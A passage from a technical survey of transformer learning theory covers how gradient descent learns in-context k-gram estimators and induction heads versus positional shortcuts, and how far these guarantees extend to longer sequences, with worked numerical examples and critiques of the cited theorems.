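Even in this reduced problem, plain gradient descent favors the most recent tokens, whereas a k-gram estimator needs all k. Under the appendix's assumptions, the gradient is largest for the previous token and shrinks with each step further back. The training algorithm therefore rescales the gradients for lags 2 to k to match the gradient for lag 1, which requires knowing k in advance. By comparison, in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, training can select among sets of lags, although each head is given its own lag at the start.

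According to Theorems 9 and 10, with the rescaling, the trained head puts weight 1/k on each of the last k tokens, and the model becomes a conditional k-gram estimator. But equal weights lose the order of the tokens, which the powers of 3 preserved. Suppose a sequence contains only the tokens A and B, and each token repeats the one two steps back with probability 0.9. After A B the next token is probably A, and after B A it is probably B. A head with equal weights pools the two contexts, so the model gives A and B probability 0.5 each after either one.

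Theorem 9, for second-order chains with two tokens, excludes this case by assuming reversibility. A direct calculation shows that the reversibility condition, as printed, requires A B and B A to have the same next-token probabilities. Pooling them then does no harm on long sequences, but the theorem covers only chains in which the order of the last two tokens doesn't matter.

Theorem 10, which is stated for any order, has a more serious problem. Read literally, it covers no chain of order two or higher that uses more than one token. The theorem treats each block of k tokens as a state and requires detailed balance, meaning that every move between two blocks is as frequent as the reverse move. With k = 2, the chain can move from block A B to B C, but it can move back only if C is the same token as A. Every token must therefore equal the one two steps back, so the sequence is either constant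 or alternates between two tokens. The theorem also requires an aperiodic chain, which excludes the alternating sequences. The same argument works for larger k.

### Experiments on orders one to three

The evidence that training can find higher-order circuits is experimental. The paper's experiments train two-layer, single-head transformers, based on GPT-2, on random two-token chains of order 1, 2 and 3. Each row of a transition matrix is drawn uniformly from the probability distributions over the two tokens. Training lasts 30,000 steps, with sequence lengths of 8, 32 or 64 and five repetitions.

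For third-order chains, the first layer's average attention increases from the most recent of the three previous positions to the oldest, and is close to zero beyond them. This matches the pattern of the hand-built weights and contradicts the equal weights of Theorem 10. Training can therefore find an encoding that depends on token order, although the paper doesn't check whether the weights grow by factors of 3. The paper also compares the second layer's attention with the ideal k-gram pattern on three randomly drawn sequences for each chain order, and finds a close resemblance.

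These comparisons are visual. The paper reports no losses or forecast errors for the trained networks, and it doesn't test them on matrices from a different prior or on chains of a different order. *Transformers on Markov Data* also reports that two- and three-layer transformers learn chains of much higher order than earlier researchers had expected.

A theoretical result suggests why training might still stop at a lower order. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites Varre and colleagues (2025), who characterize in-context n-gram estimators as near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. A network that has learned to count with a short context could then stay near those weights for a long time, even though better weights that use a longer context exist.

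## When training provably ends in a positional shortcut

A network that settles for too short a context has a higher training loss than necessary, so the problem is at least visible during training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a failure that can't be detected from the training data. Two solutions to their task give the right answer on every training sequence, but only one, an induction head, still works when the same pattern appears at different positions. They prove that the same architecture and training algorithm can produce either solution, depending on the distribution of the training sequences.

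### Copying the token after a trigger

In this task, N_trg of the N tokens in the vocabulary are triggers. Each sequence contains one randomly chosen trigger twice, and a random output token follows its first occurrence. The model has to predict that output token when the trigger comes up again. All other tokens are fillers, which the generator picks at random from the non-triggers. With ℓ₁ fillers at the start and ℓ₂ fillers between the output and the second trigger, the sequence is

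ℓ₁ fillers, trigger, output, ℓ₂ fillers, trigger → output.

The pairing of trigger and output changes with every sequence, so memorizing pairs doesn't help the model. The second trigger is at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3, and the answer is at position ℓ₁ + 2.

All training sequences have ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ = ℓ, so the answer is always at the midpoint, position (T + 1)/2. Each value of ℓ has probability q_ℓ. For ℓ = 4, the trigger is at positions 5 and 11 and the answer is at position 6. A model can copy the token after the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or ignore the trigger and copy the token at the midpoint.

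Test sequences can have ℓ₁ ≠ ℓ₂. Suppose the first trigger moves to position 2 and the length stays at 11. The induction head copies the correct token from position 3, while the shortcut copies a filler from position 6. The dependency structure has changed, because the token to be predicted now depends on a different position.

### What a single attention layer has to see

The model has one attention layer with one head,

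f = W_V X softmax(Xᵀ W_KQ x_T).

The columns of X are the input vectors x₁, …, x_T. The matrix W_KQ scores each position against the last one, and W_V turns the attended vector into a score for each possible next token. There is no earlier layer to copy the previous token to each position, so Kawata and colleagues put that token into the input:

x_t = [ p_t ; e(z_t) ; e(z_{t−1}) ],

where p_t is a one-hot code for the position and e(z_t) is the one-hot vector of the token there.

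Without the third block, no choice of weights solves the task. A direct argument with four sequences shows this, with W as the trigger and C as a filler:

| Sequence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| W A C B W | A |
| C A W B W | B |
| W B C A W | B |
| C B W A W | A |

If x_t contains only the position and the current token, each position's contribution to the output depends only on that position, its token, and the last token, which is the same in all four sequences. Before the softmax divides by its total, the sum of these contributions to the score of A minus the score of B has to be positive for the top and bottom sequences and negative for the middle two. But the top and bottom sequences together have the same tokens at the same positions as the middle two together, so the sums for each pair add up to the same number, which can't be both positive and negative.

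*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more general limit that allows any number of heads and any way of decoding the output. For one layer to solve the task, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. The proof places bits at the even positions and marks one of them with a symbol just before it. The attention layer must summarize all the bits without using the mark, so the summary must contain about n/2 bits. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and about log n bits of precision. The one-hot position codes of Kawata and colleagues already have at least n dimensions, so this bound alone would not rule out their model without the third block.

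Their theorem therefore skips the step in which the model learns which position to copy from, which takes up most of the proof by Nichani and colleagues. It adds a difficulty, though, because its matching layer can use position codes as well as tokens. The second layer in the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues scores only tokens, so it cannot learn this shortcut.

### The max-sum ratio and the theorem

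Training starts with both matrices at zero. It takes one gradient step on W_V, while attention is still uniform, and then one large step on W_KQ. The outcome depends on a single number, the max-sum ratio of the training distribution:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

The two triggers are ℓ + 2 positions apart, so R measures how varied these distances are, with extra weight on short ones. If all training sequences have the same ℓ, then R = 1. If K values of ℓ have equal q_ℓ/ℓ, then R = 1/K.

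Theorem 5 covers training on the population loss, with learning rates η_V ≲ 1 and η_V η_KQ ≳ (N/N_trg)³ log N. It states that two thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ exist, both of order 1/N_trg, such that:

- If R < ε₁, the model ranks the correct token first on every sequence of the task, for all ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ up to the maximum length the position codes allow.
- If R > ε₂, the model gives a wrong answer on at least one sequence with ℓ₁ ≠ ℓ₂.

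The appendix adds the assumptions that ℓ is at least 4, that N_trg grows more slowly than N^(1/3), and that T grows more slowly than N/N_trg².

The guarantee for small R holds for every choice of fillers, including at positions that training never reached. However, it covers only the ranking of the tokens. Because η_V is small, the model's probabilities are all still close to 1/N after the two steps, and the training loss has barely moved from log N. The theorem doesn't cover later training.

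The guarantee also covers only the triggers that appeared in training. The token-matching part of the trained W_KQ has entries for these triggers and almost nothing for other tokens. If a non-trigger token recurs at the end of a test sequence, the head has no signal pointing to the token that followed it earlier. Bietti and colleagues saw the same restriction in their experiments when all training sequences shared the same triggers.

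For large R, the theorem guarantees only that the model fails on at least one sequence. The proof constructs that sequence by filling it with copies of a single token u, so a head that attends anywhere except around the two triggers predicts u. The theorem does not show how often the model fails on typical test sequences.

### How the two signals compete

At the start, every position gets attention 1/T and every token has probability 1/N. The first gradient step links a feature of the context to an answer if that feature is more common when the answer is correct. The answer token always appears twice in the input, as the token at position ℓ + 2 and in the previous-token block of position ℓ + 3. After the step, W_V copies both the token at the attended position and the token before it, with equal strength.

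The second step raises the scores of positions whose vectors now favour the correct answer, which are ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3. The gradient multiplies the features at these positions by the features at the last position and averages over the training sequences. Output tokens and fillers are random, so their products nearly cancel. Positions and triggers recur, and their products remain. Up to smaller terms,

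W_KQ ∝ (1/N_trg) Σ_w Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/T_ℓ) [ p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} ; 0 ; e(w) ] [ p_{T_ℓ} ; e(w) ; 0 ]ᵀ,

where w runs over the triggers and T_ℓ = 2ℓ + 3 is the last position. The factor 1/T_ℓ appears because a change in one score moves the output less when more positions share the attention.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the two competing signals:

- The shortcut pairs the last position T_ℓ with the midpoint and has strength q_ℓ/T_ℓ. All triggers reinforce this link, but only the sequences with that particular ℓ do.
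- The induction head pairs the last token w with positions where w is the previous token, and it has strength (1/N_trg) Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/T_ℓ. Sequences of every length reinforce this link, but only the share 1/N_trg that contains the trigger w.

The strongest shortcut link divided by the induction signal equals N_trg times the max-sum ratio R, computed with 2ℓ + 3 in place of ℓ. This substitution changes R by at most a constant factor, which the proof ignores, so the two signals are about equally strong when R is near 1/N_trg. More varied lengths split the shortcut into many weak links without weakening the induction signal, while more triggers weaken only the induction signal.

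On training sequences, both signals select the midpoint. On a test sequence with ℓ₁ ≠ ℓ₂, they select different positions, and the second step is so large that the softmax puts nearly all attention on the position with the highest score.

The product also contains cross terms. One of them pairs the trigger at the end of the test sequence, whatever the sequence's length, with the positions where answers often appeared in training. If all training lengths are equally likely, this term is strongest for the shortest training sequences. It produces a second kind of wrong answer, copied from near the left end of the sequence.

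### A concentrated and a spread-out distribution

Suppose there are four triggers, so the reference value 1/N_trg is 0.25. In a concentrated training distribution, ℓ is 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The values of q_ℓ/ℓ are 0.225 and 0.02, so R = 0.225/0.245 = 0.92, far above 0.25. In a spread-out distribution, ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 4 to 15, so R = (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/15) = 0.25/1.485 = 0.17, below 0.25.

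The theorem fixes its thresholds only up to constants, so this comparison doesn't settle the outcome by itself. The appendix gives a formula for the score of every position, including the cross terms and the smaller corrections. Here are the scores for the test sequence with the trigger at positions 2 and 11, calculated directly for a very large vocabulary and without the common factor:

| Training lengths | Triggers | R | 1/N_trg | Answer (position 3) | Shortcut (position 6) | Shortcut (position 7) |
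|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (90%) or 5 (10%) | 4 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 4 to 15 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.0118 | 0.0084 | 0.0102 |
| 4 to 15 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.0052 | 0.0080 | 0.0089 |

After training on the concentrated distribution, the head attends to the midpoint and its neighbour and outputs a filler. After training on the spread-out distribution with four triggers, it outputs the correct answer by a small margin, and the same formula shows that this holds wherever the first trigger is. With eight triggers, the induction signal is half as strong, and the same training lengths lead to the shortcut.

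For four triggers and lengths spread evenly from 4 upwards, the formula places the switch where the longest ℓ increases from 12 to 13 and R falls from 0.197 to 0.186. The true boundary in this example is therefore somewhat below 1/N_trg = 0.25.

The proof leaves a much wider gap, because its inequalities are loose. As printed, they guarantee an induction head for four triggers only if the ratio, computed with 2ℓ + 3, is below about 0.012. An even spread from 4 upwards reaches that value only when the longest ℓ is around 18 million. The inequalities for the failure case need at least 42 triggers before they apply at all. For large numbers of triggers, the two proven thresholds differ by a factor of about 110, and the theorem is silent about ratios in between. (The appendix also prints the inequality for the success case the wrong way round, though the proof uses the correct direction.)

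### How many sequences are enough

Theorem 6 gives the same conclusion, with high probability, for a finite training set. It uses separate samples for the two gradient steps. Up to constants and powers of log N, the step on W_V needs

M_V ≳ (N⁵/N_trg²) · ( Σ √q_ℓ / Σ (q_ℓ/ℓ) )²

sequences, and the step on W_KQ needs

M_KQ ≳ (N³/N_trg²) · ( Σ √q_ℓ )².

The thresholds for R may differ from those in Theorem 5 but are still of order 1/N_trg. The proof bounds the distance between the sample gradient and the population gradient. The sum of square roots arises because each length has to be common enough in the sample for its contribution to be accurate.

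For K equally likely lengths, (Σ √q_ℓ)² equals K, so the estimated number of sequences needed grows with the variety of lengths. For 16 tokens and two triggers, a setting that Kawata and colleagues use in their experiments, the formula for M_V gives 2.4 million sequences if ℓ is always 3 and 38 million if ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8, with all constants and logarithms set to 1. The experiments use 8,192, so in practice the mechanism appears with far less data than the theorem requires.

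### Longer contexts make the induction head easier to learn

Because R divides each probability by ℓ, short sequences strengthen the shortcut disproportionately. If ℓ is spread evenly from 1 to K, R falls only as 1/log K, so K must grow exponentially with the number of triggers for R to reach 1/N_trg. If the shortest length is proportional to N_trg, a K proportional to N_trg is enough.

Longer sequences cost more to process, since the work in an attention layer grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore look for the distribution that minimizes the average of ℓ² while keeping R at or below 1/N_trg. Under this constraint, no single length may supply more than 1/N_trg of the sum Σ q_ℓ/ℓ, so at least N_trg lengths have to take part. The cheapest choice uses the shortest ones, 1 to N_trg, in equal shares. This makes the probabilities proportional to ℓ:

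q_ℓ = 2ℓ / (N_trg (N_trg + 1)) for ℓ = 1, …, N_trg, and 0 for longer ones.

A direct calculation for eight triggers compares three distributions that satisfy the constraint:

| Distribution of ℓ | Lengths used | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| Even, starting at 1 | 1 to 1,674 | about 935,000 |
| Even, starting at 8 | 8 to 20 | 210 |
| Optimal, proportional to ℓ | 1 to 8 | 36 |

The optimum sits exactly at the threshold 1/N_trg, so it depends on that threshold being exact. It also uses lengths below 4, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. For four triggers, the optimal probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the score formula still holds at these short lengths, the resulting model attends to the wrong position on a test sequence with triggers at positions 7 and 11. The midpoint, position 6, gets a score of 0.052, while the answer at position 8 gets 0.029. Training data would therefore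 need a margin, for instance by using more lengths with the same proportional rule.

Kawata and colleagues' objective counts only the computation per sequence. They point out that a different objective, such as one that includes the number of training sequences, would change the optimum.

### Experiments with one and three layers

The first experiments train the one-layer model with the two gradient steps, using learning rates of 1,000 and 10,000. The first rate, used for W_V, is far above the order-1 rate in the theorem. Kawata and colleagues inspect the learned W_KQ for 16 tokens and two triggers. When ℓ is always 3, the largest entries link position 9 to position 5, the midpoint, and trigger matching is weak by comparison. When ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8, the positional links are scattered over many positions and trigger matching dominates. By the paper's definition, R is 1 in the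 first run and 0.27 in the second, above and below the reference value of 0.5.

They then trained a model for each pair of shortest and longest ℓ between 3 and 15 and tested it on 1,024 sequences. The test sequences had total lengths from the training range, but the first trigger was moved so that ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ differed. With the shortest ℓ fixed, accuracy tended to rise as the longest ℓ increased. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of lengths before it generalized, as the theory predicts.

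The wrong answers also had the predicted form. Models trained on a narrow range often output the token at the midpoint of the test sequence. In some errors, they copied the token at the leftmost position where answers had appeared in training, which fits the cross term between triggers and positions. Both kinds of error became rarer as the range widened. Their rates slightly overstate the use of the shortcut because they include some cases where the copied token happened to be correct.

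A further experiment tests whether the effect depends on the simplified setting. It trains a network with three attention layers, feed-forward layers and residual connections on 32,768 sequences, updating all weights together with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The input has no previous-token block, so the network has to build that information itself. There are 32 tokens and a single trigger. The shortest ℓ ranges from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40, and training stops once accuracy on new sequences from the training distribution exceeds 90%.

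Here too, more varied lengths improved accuracy on the shifted sequences and reduced the errors from the shortcut, but the transition was more gradual. With one trigger, the reference value 1/N_trg is 1, which R can never exceed. The experiment therefore supports the general trend but doesn't test where the threshold lies. Because training stopped at 90% accuracy, the experiment also doesn't show whether a model that starts with the shortcut would abandon it later.

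Test accuracy in these experiments says nothing about sequences longer than those in training.

### Success theorems and theorems with two outcomes

Neither Nichani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues prove that their trained models fail on any input, so the failures described earlier came from separate calculations. Kawata and colleagues cover both success and failure in one statement. They locate the weights after two training steps for any distribution of lengths, then analyze those weights to prove a guarantee in one case and give a counterexample in the other. All the training distributions have the same correct rule and allow the same perfect training accuracy, so the outcome depends on how much evidence each one gives for the rule compared with the shortcut. The result applies to a very specific setting, with only two steps of training and a previous-token record that the model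 is given and doesn't have to learn.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the data when induction competes with stored knowledge. In its task, common tokens have a usual partner that the weights can memorize. Once the network has memorized these pairs, the induction circuit gets almost no gradient from sequences where the usual partner is correct. It still learns from queries about rare tokens, which make up a share f_r of the data, and from queries about common tokens whose partner differs in the current context, which make up a share f_v of the rest. If both shares are 10%, only 19% of the data still trains the induction circuit. The paper also proves that, when distractors dominate the context, the circuit's gradient is proportional to burstiness, the tendency of relevant tokens to recur within one context.

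Greater variety doesn't always help. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, by Ye, Fu and colleagues, studies networks that decide whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a disentangled transformer with L layers can do this for graphs of diameter up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers. Whether training finds the general method depends on whether most training graphs lie within that limit. Longer training sequences favour the general solution for copying after a trigger, but for connectivity, too many graphs beyond the network's capacity can prevent training from finding it.

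## Longer sequences than in training

The convergence theorems for Markov chains each fix one sequence length and give guarantees only at that length. Their proofs don't carry over unchanged to longer test sequences. A longer sequence contains more transitions, so the counts are more accurate, and during training it also lets the proofs follow the attention strength β to a higher value. At test time, a longer sequence only makes the counts more accurate, because β stays where training left it. In some models, the longer input also uses weights that training never adjusted.

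Suppose there are four equally common tokens, and the current token's usual successor has probability 0.7 while the other three tokens have 0.1 each. Training on plain chains of 100 tokens has produced an induction head with β = 5. Ignoring sampling noise, it gives the usual successor a probability of 0.69. The direct calculations below apply this head to longer inputs.

### Positions without a trained row

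In the transformer that Nichani and colleagues analyze, the first layer has a separate row of attention scores for each position. Gradient descent at length 100 never changes row 101, because the training loss doesn't depend on it. This holds even for a plain chain, which specifies a parent for position 101. A random structure over 100 positions doesn't specify one, so the correct contents of row 101 are undefined.

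If the new rows of A₁ stay at their initial value of zero, each new position copies the average of all the tokens up to that point instead of its left neighbour. A quarter of those tokens equal the current token, so the second layer gives every new position a score of β/4, regardless of which token precedes it. Each new position therefore has a weight of 3.5, compared with 148 for a true match, but the new positions soon outnumber the matches. The predicted probability of the usual successor falls to 0.49 at 1,000 tokens and 0.29 at 10,000, close to the token's overall frequency of 0.25.

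In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) study the general problem for one attention head whose scores depend only on positions. They fit the head at the training length, then apply the same weights to a longer sequence. They measure success by the share of new positions at which the highest score still falls on the correct earlier position.

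If every position has its own learned code, the codes beyond the training length are arbitrary. Han and colleagues model them as random and prove that, when the correct position is also new, the head finds it no more often than random guessing among the new positions. In their simulations, the head succeeded 3.4% of the time at length 30, compared with 11% for guessing, and 1.6% at length 60, compared with 2.6%. Reusing the code of the last trained position for all new ones doesn't help, because the new positions then have identical scores and the head can't single out the previous token.

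### Distances instead of positions

A model can avoid this by scoring distances, such as "one step back". Han and colleagues prove that if one distance c has a strictly higher score than every other, then at any position with at least c tokens before it, the highest score falls on the token c steps back, however long the sequence is. A head that has learned to attend to the previous token has c = 1, so it still gives that token the highest score in longer sequences.

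If the distance to the right token grows with the sequence, as when the second half repeats the first, a head of this kind cannot keep attending to that token, and the share of new positions it gets right tends to zero. The distance also grows with the sequence for the midpoint shortcut in the trigger task of Kawata and colleagues.

The encoding must also be able to give the right distance the highest score. ALiBi lowers scores in proportion to distance, so the current token gets the highest positional score and a single head can't use ALiBi to pick out the previous token. Rotary encodings (RoPE) also make scores depend on distance, but they can give the previous token the highest score, and the fitted head found that token at every new position.

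Han and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 tokens and evaluated on sequences of 30 to 80. Across 35 combinations of encoding and task, their measure separated the six that generalized from the 29 that did not. The theory leaves out scores that compare tokens, so it covers the copying step of an induction head but not the matching step. In one induction task, they also found that models handled longer sequences by matching tokens, although positional scores alone would have failed.

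Giving the previous token the highest score isn't enough for an induction head, because the second layer uses the whole weighted average that the first layer copies. Suppose that, in the formula of Nichani and colleagues with one score per distance, the previous token has weight 0.99 at position 100. Its exponentiated score must then be 9,801 times that of any other token. At position 10,000, there are about 100 times as many other tokens. If the new distances have the same low score as the old ones, the previous token's weight drops to 0.495, and at position one million it is 0.01. The rest of the weight is spread evenly over the other earlier tokens.

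The fixed window in the model of Chen and colleagues avoids this dilution, because the number of competitors never grows. Here are the forecasts for the usual successor with and without such a window, ignoring sampling noise:

| Sequence length | With a window | Without a window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Without the window, extra context eventually makes the forecast worse. The previous token still has by far the highest score at every position, so this head would pass Han and colleagues' test perfectly.

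### The error that more context does not remove

Even the head with a window never reaches the true probability of 0.7. As in the earlier calculation for a token that makes up a quarter of the sequence, non-matching positions keep a total weight of about 0.02 at every length. The noise in the counts does shrink:

| Sequence length | Earlier matches | Typical sampling error | Weight on non-matching positions | Resulting bias |
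|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.012 |

Beyond about 6,000 tokens, the bias is larger than the typical sampling error. For the bias to shrink as fast as the sampling error, e^β would have to grow like the square root of the sequence length. This means β would have to rise by about 1.15 for every tenfold increase in length, but testing on longer sequences does not change β.

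In this example, the bias adds only about 0.0003 nats of loss per forecast. The bias is much larger at the attention strengths that the theorems guarantee. In the earlier example with three tokens and two parents, the theorem of Chen and colleagues covers training at 10,000 tokens up to an attention strength that leaves 72% of the weight on non-matching positions. That share would still be 72% on a test sequence of 100 million tokens.

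It seems possible to prove a guarantee for longer inputs for a model with a window. Nichani and colleagues prove an error bound for new transition matrices that has separate terms for noise and bias. On a longer test sequence, the noise term would use the test length and the bias term would keep the β from training. This guarantee would show that the error bound doesn't grow with length, but not that the error goes to zero. None of the papers on Markov chains includes it.

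### Tests on longer sequences

Chen and colleagues tested their trained model on new lengths and new priors together. Training used 100 tokens and a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.01, as in the simulation described earlier. The tests used eight lengths between 10 and 1,000 tokens and α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with the parents still at lags 1 and 2. The loss generally fell as the sequence got longer, though for α = 0.2 it rose slightly just above 100 tokens before falling again. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes across sequence lengths and is robust to the change of prior.

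For a fixed attention strength, the noise falls with length and the bias stays constant, so the calculation does not explain the small rise. The rise may be chance variation between test sequences.

The change of prior is milder than it looks, because a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.01 can produce any matrix without zeros. It rarely produces the spread-out rows that are common at 0.2, though, and tokens drawn from those rows are harder to predict. The average entropy of a row is 0.03 nats under the training prior and 0.14, 0.25 and 0.42 nats under the three test priors. Part of any gap in loss between the priors would therefore remain even for a forecaster who knew every matrix.

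The test sequences are also too short to show whether the loss levels off. Suppose the trained strength were 5 and the test chain followed the sum rule with three tokens, where the most likely token has probability 0.9. The bias would add about 0.005 nats to the loss, and noise in the counts would add more than that until the sequence reached roughly 1,800 tokens. So a loss that is still falling at 1,000 tokens is compatible with a permanent bias.

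Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) isolated this remaining error in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers to output the k-gram estimate itself. Because this target comes from the input sequence and not from the true transition matrix, sampling noise does not contribute to the loss. As the test sequences got longer, the loss levelled off at a value that was lower for longer training sequences and higher for larger vocabularies and larger k.

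A fixed attention strength would produce this pattern if longer training sequences lead to larger strengths, as the training theorems suggest. The experiment doesn't show that leftover attention weight on non-matching positions is the cause. Dilution in the first layer or errors elsewhere in the network could also leave a constant loss.

### When agreement on short sequences is enough

Izzo and colleagues also prove theorems about sequence length, without analysing training. They compare two functions, f and g, where f can represent the correct solution and g the trained network. They prove that if f and g agree closely on every sequence up to some length N, the two functions agree approximately on sequences of any length. They also bound how large N must be.

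Both functions are limit transformers, which are idealized transformers with unlimited context. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) introduced the concept and showed that some finite N exists for tasks that these models can express, but did not estimate its size.

For two attention layers, the bound of Izzo and colleagues is

N ≲ ( max(C(f), C(g)) / ε )^max(1/γ(f), 1/γ(g), 3).

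Here ε is the largest disagreement on the short sequences, and C is a complexity measure that grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights and of the second layer's matching weights. The positional margin γ is the smallest gap between a head's highest positional score and its next highest. The functions do not use absolute positions, and their positional scores distinguish only the most recent τ + 1 tokens, including the current one.

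The proof takes a long sequence x and constructs a short sequence z such that f gives nearly the same output on both sequences, and so does g. Since f and g agree on z, they nearly agree on x. For an induction head, z has to preserve the statistics of which token follows which, so the proof builds z from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive tokens in x, because scattered tokens would lose those statistics. With blocks of 20 tokens on average, about 95% of the neighbouring pairs in z are also neighbours in x, and the rest are false pairs created where blocks join.

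The class also counters dilution by multiplying the first layer's positional scores by the logarithm of the position. In the four-token example, the previous token's lead at position 100 is log 9,801, almost exactly 2 × log 100. With this scaling, its weight at position i is about 1 − 1/i, so the copying gets sharper as the sequence grows. Ordinary transformers don't rescale their scores, so this scaling is an assumption about the learner.

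Izzo and colleagues apply the bound to the k-gram estimate, so their result is the closest of the length theorems to the Markov chain results. They argue heuristically that a transformer of complexity ε^(−Θ(k²)) approximates the estimate to within ε, so a training length of the same form suffices. If the constant hidden in that exponent were 6, an induction head with k = 1 would need training sequences of about a million tokens for ε = 0.1 and 10¹² tokens for ε = 0.01.

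The approximation can't hold on every sequence, because the second layer's strength, β, doesn't grow with length in this class. With β = 5, a single match among 1,000 positions gets an attention weight of 0.13. The argument therefore holds only if the current context recurs at a steady rate.

The theorem also doesn't establish that gradient descent produces a suitable g. A low average loss doesn't imply close agreement on every short sequence, and the required N depends on the size of g's weights, which only an analysis of training could bound. Of the two steps of a guarantee, Izzo and colleagues provide a version of step 2 for a very broad set of weights and leave out step 1.

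For a single attention layer, the paper proves a result that requires f and g to agree only on average over sequences of independent tokens, whose frequencies come from a Dirichlet distribution. Under this weaker assumption, the error on long sequences is of order √ε instead of ε. A similar result is expected for Markov chains, but the paper doesn't prove one. A single layer also can't form an induction head unless its input includes previous-token information.

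### When only a few tokens matter

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) instead assume that training finds the function with the lowest expected loss on sequences of length L/2 to L, within a class that generalizes attention heads. They ask whether this function also has a loss of at most ε at some larger length.

They first show that the answer must depend on the data. If the learned function differs from the true one on any long sequence, the test data could consist of only that sequence. The earlier point that a training loss doesn't constrain the function on inputs that never occur in training therefore applies to length as well.

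Golowich and colleagues assume that the data are sparse, meaning that k informative tokens in each sequence alone determine the answer and the remaining tokens are independent draws from a fixed background distribution. They prove that if k doesn't grow with sequence length, the best function on short sequences also works on long ones. The proof also requires the class of functions to satisfy a locality condition, which they acknowledge is typically violated in practice. They remove this condition with an idealized version of position coupling, a technique that gives corresponding tokens the same position label. In their experiments, length generalization improved steadily as k decreased.

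One of their examples, k-gram retrieval, is close to what an induction head does. The last k tokens repeat k consecutive tokens from a random earlier point, and the model must output the token that followed the earlier copy. The answer depends only on the two copies and that token, 2k + 1 tokens in total, however long the sequence is.

However, good performance is possible only at lengths well below the number of possible groups of k tokens, because longer sequences repeat groups by chance. With k = 1 and a vocabulary of 1,000, a sequence of 10,000 tokens contains about ten other copies of the last token, and nothing marks the intended one. Even the best possible guess is right only about one time in ten.

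The theorem doesn't cover the in-context Markov chain task. The task's tokens depend on one another, a case that Golowich and colleagues leave to future work. The task also isn't sparse, because a count-based forecast uses every earlier match, and the number of matches grows with the sequence. If the forecast used only a fixed number of matches, its sampling error would not shrink as the sequence grew.

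### Length guarantees from training dynamics

A few theorems analyze gradient descent itself and apply to longer sequences, but on other tasks. Kawata and colleagues' theorem covers trigger sequences longer than any in training. Izzo and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent generalizes to longer inputs when the task is to select a few relevant tokens.

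The most developed result is by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. In their task, a sequence lists relations between variables, such as b = −a and c = +b, followed by a starting value, such as a = −1. The model then writes out the value of each variable in order, b = 1 and then c = 1. In general, each relation applies an action from some group to the previous value. At each step, the model has to find the relation for the next variable and the current value, then apply the action to that value.

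The model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, with no positional encoding. Each input vector represents a whole relation or a whole answer, and only two blocks of the attention matrix are trainable. Training uses the population loss throughout. The feed-forward layer first learns the actions from one-step problems while the attention stays uniform, and then the attention layer learns from two-step problems.

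The theorem concerns groups in which exactly one action leads from any value to any other, such as rotations of a dial. It shows that after this training, the model solves problems of up to order d^(c*) steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c* is a constant between 0 and 1, with an error that vanishes as d grows. Accuracy is measured with the model given the correct earlier answers at each step.

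Dilution limits the length, as in the first layer without a window. After training, all but about d^(−c*) of the attention goes to the relation and the value that the model needs. Suppose the irrelevant items in a two-step problem have a total weight of 0.001. The last step of a 100-step problem has 198 irrelevant items instead of two, and if each has the same score as before, their total weight rises to 0.09. At 1,000 steps it would be 0.5. Training on short problems therefore carries over only to lengths at which the higher scores of the relevant items still outweigh the number of irrelevant ones.

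For the group of all permutations of n values, the theorem's guarantee extends only to twice the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors, which are other relations in the input whose action also happens to give the right answer. Attending to a distractor does no harm in training, so the loss can become small before the attention is sharp.

The number of distractors can't be the whole explanation, because the probability that a random other relation is a distractor is similar in the paper's experiments on rotations of six values (1/6) and permutations of five (1/5). The theorem also gives only a lower bound on how sharp the attention becomes, so it doesn't prove that the permutation model fails beyond twice its training length. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, in which accuracy on rotations stayed nearly perfect at much longer lengths,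 while accuracy on permutations held up only within a constant factor of the training length.

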